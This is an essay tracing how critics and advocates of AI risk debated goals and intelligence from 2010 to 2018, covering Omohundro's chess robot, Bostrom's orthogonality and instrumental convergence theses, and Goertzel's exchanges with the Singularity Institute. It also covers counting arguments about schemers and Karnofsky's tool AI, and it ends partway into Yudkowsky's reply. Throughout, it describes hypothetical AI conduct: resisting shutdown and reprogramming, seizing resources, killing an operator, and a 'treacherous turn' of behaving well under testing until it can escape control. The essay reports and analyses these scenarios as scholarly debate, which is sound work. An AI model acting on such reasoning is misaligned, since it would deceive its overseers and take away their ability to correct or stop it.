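# How critics and advocates of AI risk misread each other on goals and intelligence, 2010–2018

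## What the two sides were arguing about

Advocates of AI risk held that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for humanity and that people should work on preventing one before such machines exist. Critics rejected that argument or thought it much overstated. Between 2010 and 2018, much of the debate was about what a very intelligent machine would try to do. Many critics objected that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In the argument they wrote down between 2008 and 2014, advocates began with a harmless goal and asked what a capable planner would do to reach it.

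### A chess robot and its off switch

On March 3, 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a ten-minute talk in Memphis about a chess-playing robot, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle many kinds of task. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript, he explained that the robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. The robot ranks its possible actions by the chess they lead to, and it can't play once it is off, so letting someone reach the switch ranks near the bottom.

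Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extended the example of the same robot. If the robot predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist becomes the better plan, because its goal counts only chess games and gives murder no negative weight. It also has reason to rob banks and break into other machines, since money would buy chess books and tutors, and more computing power would help to run its algorithms. It would even resist a programmer who wanted to add checkers to its goal, because playing checkers would take time away from chess.

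In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2007) extended the claim to sufficiently advanced systems of any design. He argued that they would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change and themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and defined them as those "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". That condition is easy to miss, but it makes the paper a warning about what engineers will get if they take no precautions. Omohundro thought that careful design could prevent the harm.

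Omohundro borrowed an argument from economics for expecting a machine to plan this consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off by their own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that avoids every such loss must act as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Competition and natural selection create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies that somebody currently exploits. Omohundro thought a machine able to rewrite itself would look for the others too, and remove them if the repair took few enough resources.

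### People and dates

Two organizations did the most to develop the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the safety of advanced AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, founded and directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival and long-term prospects.

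- February and March 2008: Omohundro publishes the paper on AI drives and gives the Memphis talk.
- May 2012: Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) appears in the journal *Minds and Machines*.
- January 2013: the Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly to avoid confusion with Singularity University, as MIRI (2013) announced.
- May 2013: the institute sets out its premises on a single page, MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013).
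- July 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain, with the American edition following in September, as Chen reported in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014).

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's 2012 paper gave the argument its standard form. One of his examples, a machine whose only final goal is to compute digits of pi, illustrates the whole argument. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For this machine, buying a faster processor would be an instrumental goal because it would help compute pi.

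Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", or instrumental rationality. By this definition, a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi is intelligent if it is good at finding ways to get more digits, whether or not the digits are worth having.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, among possible agents, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom pointed out that the minds we know are a narrow sample. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains have the same architecture, and they are close neighbors among all possible minds. A machine that did not evolve need not share their concern with food, offspring or reputation. The main support for the thesis is that a search for good plans can serve any goal.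 Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the example of aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips could do the same reasoning without being paid.

Bostrom attached some caveats. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal belongs to an agent only if it connects with the way the agent makes decisions, which also takes some processing power. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently desires to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. These caveats don't apply to the pi machine, because its goal is simple and intelligence helps it achieve that goal. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, defended a version that leaves out agents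 of low intelligence. Since anyone can make an agent stupider, he argued only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

Bostrom drew on David Hume to answer the objection that a clever enough mind would discover what is really worth doing and then do it. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his eighteenth-century *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant can use arithmetic to work out what sum will pay a debt, but a merchant who did not care about the debt would have no use for the total. Hume called reason "the slave of the passions" and concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. If Hume is right, the pi machine could learn every truth of ethics and go on computing pi.

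The orthogonality thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone do not motivate, but does not depend on it. Bostrom gave three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivating beliefs. It might be highly intelligent without having those beliefs. Or a system might plan extremely well while having nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Bostrom gave a similar answer to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who described a man indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday and thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on whether it was irrational, because the man could still be an excellent planner.

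This part of the paper drew criticism within the year. John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, thought that skill at prediction must include the ability to form accurate beliefs, including moral ones. He also found that defending the thesis by appeal to a mind without beliefs came close to restating it. He called the reply to Parfit "a dubious definitional game" because the skills that make a good planner might also make indifference to future Tuesdays impossible to sustain. The complaint has some force, since Bostrom mostly fended off objections and offered little positive proof. But the definition suits Bostrom's aim of working out what powerful systems would do. A machine with superb planning and a pointless goal would have the same effect on the world whether or not philosophers called it rational. Danaher leaves open whether such machines can exist.

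### Where the prediction of danger comes from

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, so it does not by itself predict danger. Bostrom wrote in his fourth footnote that almost any combination is logically possible, but this does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. Arbital puts the thesis in the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that", which leaves open what engineers will build. The thesis also allows for a kind superintelligence, and MIRI relied on it to explain why a friendly AI is possible.

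The prediction that machines will seek power comes from the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom claimed that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but avoided the word "drive".

Self-preservation is the simplest case. Suppose that the pi machine computes a million digits a second and that a technician is about to turn it off for good. If trying to block the switch has a one-in-ten chance of gaining it another hour, trying yields 360 million more digits on average. A planner that counts only digits will therefore try, unless doing so would lose more digits than that. This calculation involves no fear of death or ill will toward the technician. It depends on the goal extending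 into the future, and on the machine having information about the switch, having some way to affect it, and choosing its actions by their expected results. Bostrom accordingly limited his claim to "a fairly wide range of conditions".

Now suppose the technician leaves the power on and tries to reprogram the machine to compute digits of the square root of two instead. The reprogrammed machine would produce no more digits of pi. By the machine's current goal, that is nearly as bad as being switched off, so the machine has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom called this goal-content integrity and thought it in a sense more fundamental than survival, because software can copy itself, and a pi machine loses little when its hardware shuts down if a copy elsewhere keeps computing pi. This applies only to final goals, since any sensible agent revises its subgoals as it learns. An agent might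 still have reason to change a final goal. For example, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify the change, because nobody would make a deal with it otherwise.

Goal-content integrity also bears on the objection that a clever machine would reconsider its goal and reject it as silly. A machine whose goal is to compute digits would have to judge any change to that goal by how many digits would result. Arbital compares the machine to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders that would follow. The comparison assumes that the machine evaluates changes to itself by its present goals, which is a claim about how the machine works.

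Bostrom added three more convergent goals: greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent with a limited final goal could still pursue them. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, as long as checking used up nothing it valued and no other action had a higher expected value. A goal of calculating the first thousand digits of pi would raise the same problem. He also named conditions under which convergence weakens. An agent that lacks an easy way to get resources, or that has equally strong rivals, may not find the effort worthwhile. He also doubted that agents face a general pressure toward perfect consistency, which Omohundro had relied on, because an agent may lose little by keeping incoherent beliefs if it expects no clever bookmaker to exploit them.

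Danaher wrote that Bostrom's warning relies more on convergence than on orthogonality, and might survive even if orthogonality were false. That is nearly right, but as Danaher himself allowed, friendliness would be guaranteed if greater intelligence led every agent to true moral beliefs and moved it to act on them. Orthogonality removes that guarantee, though the reason to expect a threat comes from convergence. The size of that threat is still disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that the leading defenses of convergence establish a version strong enough for the case for risk.

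### The further premises

A machine that calculates pi on an old laptop in a locked room has the same reasons to protect itself as a superintelligent one, but it threatens nobody. To argue from the two theses to a catastrophe, advocates also needed premises about how much power machines would have, which goals they would really have, and whether people could correct a mistake in time.

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) starts with great capability. He argued that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that it could shape the future by itself. MIRI described how an AI could become that capable. If it were smart enough, it could improve its own algorithms or obtain more computers, use the gains to improve itself again, and reach very high levels of intelligence before running out of quick improvements. The convergent reasons support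 different actions depending on how capable a machine is. A weak pi machine gets the most digits by cooperating with the people who maintain it, but one strong enough to do without them may get more by other means. Bostrom warned that once the machine expected more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn".

The argument next requires that the machine's goals differ from what people want. Bostrom expected this because a program that counts how many digits of pi are in memory is easy to write, while nobody knows how to write one that measures human flourishing. A team in a hurry to get its AI working might therefore install the easy goal. He concluded that, "absent a special effort", the first superintelligence may have some such random or simple final goal. MIRI added that getting a goal almost right may not help much, just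 as dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90 percent similar to the person being called. A machine with the goal of making people happy might only stimulate the pleasure centers of their brains. The pi machine represents all such cases, including those in which the builders meant well.

Advocates disagreed about how hard it would be to do better. MIRI expected it to take a large but limited amount of extra work, and worried that less careful projects would finish first. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that he had "seen no evidence that it's extremely hard" to give machines goals that match human values, but warned that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behavior in a more complicated form.

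Finally, people have to fail to notice the bad goal, or notice it too late. Bostrom counted this among the "loose ends" of his argument and conceded that it might seem incredible that a project would release such a machine, or that the wider society would let it. He argued that testing the machine in a closed environment, and releasing it only if it behaved well, could fail because of a "treacherous turn". A pi machine that understands its situation can predict that its makers will shut it down or reprogram it if they see what it would do with more power. It therefore behaves well until nobody can stop it, because doing so leads to more digits. A machine that really shared its makers' aims would behave well too, so the test cannot tell the two apart. This argument applies only to machines already clever enough to recognize the test and plan around it. If a machine revealed its bad goal earlier,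 while its makers could still turn it off, they would have time to change that goal.

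## Goertzel and the Singularity Institute on possible and likely goals, 2010–2012

Ben Goertzel agreed with much of what the Singularity Institute believed about the future of AI. He founded the conference series at which Omohundro described the chess robot, and he chaired Novamente, a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2008 Novamente and the institute provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and for a time Goertzel held the title of director of research at the institute. He accepted that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but in October 2010 he attacked the claim that it probably would.

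### The "Scary Idea"

After Goertzel wrote about his current project on his blog, followers of the Singularity Institute filled the comments with warnings that he would kill everybody if he succeeded. One compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel responded with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, a post that also appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The Scary Idea was his name for the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race".

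He had found no clear written argument for this claim, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics, and he asked readers to send him a link if there was one. In the meantime he put an argument together from conversations and online material. It had four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
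- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might quickly come to have little respect for ours.
- A hard takeoff, meaning a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it through self-improvement, is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, it will very probably lead to a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

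Goertzel thought that the conclusion followed from the premises, but he did not accept them. He called the premise about random minds "reasonably plausible", though he added that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection to the universe that discourages crushing other beings. Human values seemed fairly robust to him, since they have kept changing and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before a machine had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress toward that level to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely an AGI that seemed friendly, but had not been proven so, was to turn out badly after a takeoff, and he expected experiments with early systems to help answer that.

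Goertzel's general complaint was that pointing out a scary possibility is very different from having an argument that it is likely. The complaint applies most to the last premise, because it nearly restates the Scary Idea. The premises about random minds and fragile values are presumably the reasons for believing it. But the proportion of friendly minds among all possible minds is evidence of what a project will build only if building a mind is something like picking one at random.

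The difference between possible and likely mattered for Goertzel's work. He wanted to build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and then decide whether to go further. Anyone who believed the Scary Idea would have to oppose this, since one of the toddlers might rapidly make itself far more intelligent. Goertzel also thought that waiting could kill people. He expected AGI to help cure diseases, and wrote that people who held it back over speculative worries would be killing his grandmother. If both building AGI and delaying it could kill people, choosing between them requires judging how likely each outcome is.

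Goertzel also claimed that most of the knowledgeable futurists who had come into close contact with the institute's view rejected the Scary Idea, and he named Robin Hanson, Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom. He gave no evidence that Bostrom rejected it. But in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) wrote that Bostrom was basically presenting his own version of the Scary Idea, more rigorously than anyone at the institute had. Goertzel could find no sentence in the book saying outright that ordinary engineering would probably produce machines that kill everyone, so he relied on its tone and on a chapter title, "Is the default outcome doom?" Bostrom may well have been less certain than the institute's staff in 2010, but his book makes it hard to count him as an opponent of the idea.

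### A stupid goal

Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become executive director of the institute, debated Goertzel in writing from January to March 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), the two started from nearly the same definition of intelligence. Goertzel worked with "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and Muehlhauser preferred "efficient cross-domain optimization". By either definition, a machine could be highly intelligent while trying to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel came up with this example himself, and he found this way of thinking useful in his work. But he also felt that the goal was in a sense stupid, because it was "out of harmony with the Cosmos".

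Muehlhauser replied that "stupid" here was not the opposite of "intelligent" as either of them had defined it. If Goertzel meant that the goal was stupid by the standard of his own goals, that was to be expected, and it had no bearing on what would be a smart goal for a different agent. Goertzel took him to be insisting that Muehlhauser's definition was the correct one. Muehlhauser said that he had only stipulated a definition and would happily use another. To avoid the word "intelligent", he asked whether a machine that already had the Mickey Mouse goal, and had far more than human skill at achieving goals, would decide to change it. He thought this unlikely, for the same reasons that Omohundro's chess robot resists a change to its goal.

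Goertzel did not take up that question. He wrote in March that he couldn't say anything confident about a mind so much more intelligent than his own, but his intuition was that a Mickey Mouse machine was impossible. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with other intelligent processes, so a real system might have to rely partly on implicit processes that interact with the world, and its goals might drift. He described a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact freely with the universe and revise its top-level goals based on experience. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and added that the institute had none for the possibility of a Mickey Mouse machine.

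Muehlhauser asked what a machine would do if it had the goal, while Goertzel asked which goals a machine was likely to acquire. Both could have been right. A machine with the goal of making Mickey Mouse images might guard that goal forever, even if no realistic way of building and teaching a machine would ever produce one. Muehlhauser's answer therefore did not show that such machines were likely, and Goertzel's gave no reason to think that a machine with a bad goal would give it up. Goertzel's definition also offered people little protection, because a system that drifts away from making Mickey Mouse images could drift toward another goal that has no place for human beings.

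The two positions do conflict over how a real machine would change its goals. Muehlhauser assumed a planner that judges any change by its present goal. Goertzel suspected that much of what happens in an intelligent system never passes through such a planner, so its goals could change without the system deciding to change them. This is a question about how machines work, and researchers could have studied part of it in early systems. Muehlhauser dropped the example the next day so that they could move on.

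Goertzel recalled that in a 2010 class at Rutgers University, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute told his students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from the space of minds had practically no chance of being friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He and others wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society. According to Goertzel, Salamon then made the weaker claim that the risk was not zero, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry.

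This is Goertzel's account, and Muehlhauser sympathized only if Goertzel remembered correctly. If he did, Salamon began by claiming that something was nearly certain and ended by claiming only that it was possible. The weaker claim can still justify safety research, because even a small chance of extinction is worth a good deal of effort to avoid. But it doesn't justify telling Goertzel that his project would almost certainly kill everyone, which was what had annoyed him.

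Goertzel asked the institute to publicly give up the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the idea was commonly held at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. He promised to write one for "whatever I end up believing" once he had worked through the arguments. A reader commenting below the dialogue thought it strange to say that the argument was missing, and supplied one in a few lines. The reader argued that a hard takeoff would make an AI immensely powerful, that its goals would become fixed along the way, and that it had almost no chance of arriving at human values by itself, though Goertzel was not proposing to leave it to do so.

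Goertzel himself misread Omohundro. He thought the argument for basic drives rested on evolution, and so held only if many separate AIs competed for resources. His 2015 review likewise describes Omohundro as arguing that systems with a drive for self-preservation are more likely to survive. But Omohundro's chess robot has no rivals, and it would have the same reason to resist being switched off if it were the only machine in the world.

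### From what can exist to what will

Bostrom's paper on orthogonality appeared two months after the dialogue's last entry. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, then argued in detail that machines like the Mickey Mouse maker could exist. In *General purpose intelligence*, published in 2013, he began with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations. But Armstrong imagined that it existed, had the Mickey Mouse goal and tried to design an ordinary program to pursue that goal in our world. If it succeeded, the program would be a possible machine of the kind Goertzel doubted. Armstrong argued that anyone who denies such a program can exist must hold that even this designer would fail, and that a human society with huge resources and a million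 years to work on it would fail too.

Armstrong argued from the variety of human beings that machines of about human intelligence could have a wide range of goals. If someone has ever had a goal, however strange, a software copy of that person's brain would have it too. A programmer could go beyond human goals by connecting a human-level AI to a simple routine that measures progress toward Mickey Mouse images and punishes the AI when there is none. Armstrong compared the routine to someone holding a gun to the AI's head.

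Armstrong's best argument about superintelligence concerns an oracle, an AI that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal is to produce Mickey Mouse images. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each plan would lead to and choose the one that produced the most images, so the pair would behave like a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks this impossible has to explain why good predictions would stop being available as soon as someone wanted to use them for a silly purpose. That is hard to explain for anyone who claims that high intelligence makes any system adopt a good goal. Armstrong claimed to have made his thesis more likely for machines people could really build, but not to have proved it. He also left aside moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants.

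Armstrong acknowledged that none of this makes a Mickey Mouse machine likely. He wrote that the first AIs will come from a particular team with particular methods, which "will likely focus on a narrow target in the space of goals". He concluded that the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that they can't rely on high intelligence to supply good goals. This is close to what Goertzel had told Salamon. But Armstrong argued against a very strong claim, that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Goertzel had suggested only that some goals were much likelier than others, and Armstrong's arguments don't refute that suggestion.

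In his 2015 review, Goertzel responded to Bostrom's phrase "in principle" by writing that the laws of thermodynamics allow, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken devoted to the writings of Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about it. He wanted to know which goals very intelligent minds would have in practice. He found instrumental convergence no more informative, because Bostrom had not said whether a "wide range" of goals meant 90 percent of them or a hundredth of 1 percent. He restated the Scary Idea, writing its crucial step as "it is [possible/highly probable]" that the AGIs we build will be indifferent to us, and accepted only "possible". He wrote that a mind people engineer and teach is not random, and neither are its descendants.

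This was an unfair reading of the orthogonality thesis, since Bostrom's footnote had drawn the same distinction, but it was a good question to ask about the whole argument for risk. Goertzel's reassurance also has a weakness. In the same review, he tended to agree that an AGI that starts with friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably stop pursuing them eventually. If so, we can infer less from an AGI's careful upbringing about what its distant descendants will want.

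The name "orthogonality" has probably added to the confusion, because many people use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. About ten years after Bostrom introduced the term, critics within effective altruism, a movement that has done much to promote work on AI risk, complained that its members used the name for different claims. According to these critics, members who were challenged defended the modest claim that a clever machine with terrible goals is possible. In other conversations, they took the thesis to mean that one can infer almost nothing about a machine's goals from its intelligence, so that a friendly machine would be a lucky accident. Some opponents also read the thesis as a claim about correlation. Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought that anyone who accepted the "practical version"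 of the thesis could not believe that education improves people morally. Education may well do so, but Bostrom's thesis also covers minds very different from human ones.

### Häggström's review and moral realism

In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician in Gothenburg who takes the danger seriously, reviewed the objections to both of Bostrom's theses. He considered self-referential goals, Max Tegmark's challenge from physics, moral realism, and the messiness of human motivation. He found the criticisms "far from conclusive", but thought they called for some caution about any prediction drawn from the theses. He discussed the review in an interview, *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), which also covered incoherent goals and the difficulty of separating final goals from instrumental ones. Those two problems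 are closest to Goertzel's doubts, since the argument that a machine will guard its final goal assumes that it has a definite one.

Some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis are real but narrow. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguished a strong thesis, that more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, that some suitable environment exists for more or less any such pair. Their counterexamples work only against the strong thesis. In a similar case from Häggström (2021), *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, a more powerful AI captures a machine whose goal is to have more paperclips and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy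 every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The machine calculates that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal.

Moral realism is a more serious threat to the thesis, but Häggström pointed out that it is not enough by itself. Even if killing everyone to make paperclips is objectively wrong, any sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it must move the agent to act on it, which Hume thought reason alone could never do. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström called the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubted that it holds, but he conceded that it would defeat most of his defense. He also found some circularity in his earlier reply to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why the machine couldn't see that another goal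 was better and switch. Häggström had answered that a machine that did so would never have had the paperclip goal in the first place. This answer assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he was defending. Muehlhauser had made the same assumption in his question about the Mickey Mouse machine.

Even if a machine discovered what is objectively right and acted on it, people might not be safe. Häggström recalled Bostrom's example of a world in which the objectively right thing is to create as much pleasure as possible. The machine would then have reason to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

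The same 2021 paper, a reply to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon on whether the case for risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, contains an idea that fits Goertzel's view better than anything in the 2012 dialogue. Häggström credited it to Armstrong. The idea treats a machine's final goal as a point that can move as the machine reflects and changes itself. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the tall order holds. The number of resting places may also be somewhere in between, in which case designers would have to find out which ones are good for people and start the machine where it will move toward one of them. Goertzel's stupid goals would be places where the point never comes to rest. Häggström did not claim to know which picture is correct. He argued only that the tall order might be false, which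 leaves some risk, and he added that he did not mean a tiny one. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe within a century at somewhere around 10 percent, based on a book-length argument and not on the orthogonality thesis alone.

### Counting possible goals

The idea of a random mind reappeared in arguments about machine learning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report on "schemers", AI models that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. In one argument he considered, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now would help with nearly all of them, while a model that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals. On this argument, the models that score well include, in a sense, more schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

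Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody about arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums. There are therefore 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> ways to assign an answer to every problem, a number with about 430 million digits. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network on 992 of these problems. Practically none of the assignments that get those 992 right also get even half of the others right. A counting argument therefore implies that the network will fail on problems it has not seen, but the network did not fail. Belrose and Pope also described work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on the rest. Ordinary training does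 not produce such networks, even though they exist in enormous numbers and are often quite similar to the ones it does produce.

According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is to give every possibility the same probability when nobody has shown that the process makes them equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later forum post, illustrated the problem with an old puzzle in which an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle and a random line is drawn across the circle from edge to edge. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is one third if you pick the line's two endpoints at random, one half if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and one quarter if you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how the line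 is chosen. A "random goal" is undefined in the same way, because it could mean a random description of a goal, a random pattern of behavior or a random setting of a network's weights.

Belrose and Pope also rejected the idea that a mind has a slot for its goal, which could hold any goal without changing the planning machinery. They thought training was more likely to produce a bundle of habits that people may or may not choose to describe as pursuing a goal. Goertzel had said something similar about implicit processes. If Belrose and Pope are right, we can learn little about trained networks from the fact that any goal would fit the slot. Their view doesn't refute Armstrong, who had argued only that someone could build a machine with such a slot.

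Carlsmith told them that he put more trust in a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, he said, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training would avoid them all. Belrose and Pope replied that one could once have said the same about networks that fail on new problems. The parallel is weaker here because researchers know that the addition network learned to add from testing it on new problems, whereas a schemer would pass its tests on purpose. The evidence that refutes the parody is therefore missing for schemers. Belrose and Pope also made an argument about how training works. They wrote that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, and that a schemer would have to change its behavior drastically on some subtle sign that it was no longer being tested.

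Commenters on the forum post defended counting as a starting point. One imagined every possible setting of a gigantic network's weights and argued that, of the settings that would give a superintelligence, only a vanishing fraction would give a friendly one. The post's author replied that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it no legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author accepted that counting is some evidence, but weaker evidence the further it is from how developers really train their systems. The commenter agreed that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds.

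Designers choose examples, rewards and tests, and training turns these into a network whose goals, if it has any, the designers must then try to discover. They therefore influence the goals without installing them directly. Hardly anyone in this dispute says that designers draw goals at random, and training on human writing, for example, surely favors some goals over others. If the results tend to land near what the designers intended, the danger depends on how much harm a slightly wrong goal can do. That was the premise about fragile values in Goertzel's 2010 list, but he and the institute spent far less of their dialogue on it than on random minds and Mickey Mouse.

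Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have since predicted that training AIs by methods like today's will give them preferences very different from ours, and that once these AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Because this prediction is about training, the objection that nobody builds random minds doesn't answer it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to them, objected instead that they had not stated their premises clearly and had offered an analogy with evolution when they needed a theory that could be tested against data. Goertzel had asked the institute for clear premises in 2010.

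## Karnofsky and Searle on whether a capable machine must want anything, 2012–2014

Goertzel and the Singularity Institute argued about which goals a machine would have. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky asked why a very capable machine would need goals at all. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, and people had repeatedly asked it to evaluate the institute. He took the subject seriously. GiveWell (2010) had already told its readers that AI brought "enormous risks and upsides", and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend donating to the institute. One of his three main objections was that it seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent.

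### A tool that only reports

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores each possible route on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. Users who don't like that route can change the settings and get another. An agent and a tool could both begin by calculating which action would do most to increase some quantity. The agent would then carry out the action, while the tool would display it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that such a tool wants anything. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone into choosing it.

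Karnofsky knew that someone could describe Google Maps as maximizing something, since a utility function can be fitted to any set of actions. He meant that no such quantity drives the program. He also distinguished his tool from an oracle, which the institute's supporters usually pictured as an unfriendly agent kept in a box. Another version of the oracle was an agent that wants to answer questions helpfully, which would probably be as hard to design as any other friendly AI. Karnofsky's tool would not need a box because it would not want anything.

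Karnofsky thought we should picture AGI as a tool by default, because nearly all existing software can run as one. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent system has to list and score possible actions before it takes one. If so, programmers could keep the listing and scoring and leave out the code for acting. People could then use a powerful tool to help design a safe agent, and could read its predictions of what a proposed goal would lead to before giving that goal to an agent.

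Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that developers that reckless would not take the time to use the institute's safety theory. This is a good argument against funding the theory, but it does not show that the risk is any lower.

Karnofsky was bothered that the institute had published almost nothing to show that an AGI would have to be an agent. People often referred him to Omohundro's paper on AI drives, but that paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". This definition let Omohundro argue about what agents tend to do, but not that a powerful AI will be an agent. Karnofsky was right about this gap. Muehlhauser, who read a draft of the review, acknowledged that the institute had not addressed tool AI clearly in writing.

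### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that a safe tool would be much harder to build than it sounds and would require the same specialists as a safe agent. He also renamed the tool a "planning Oracle", although Karnofsky had just explained why it was not an oracle.

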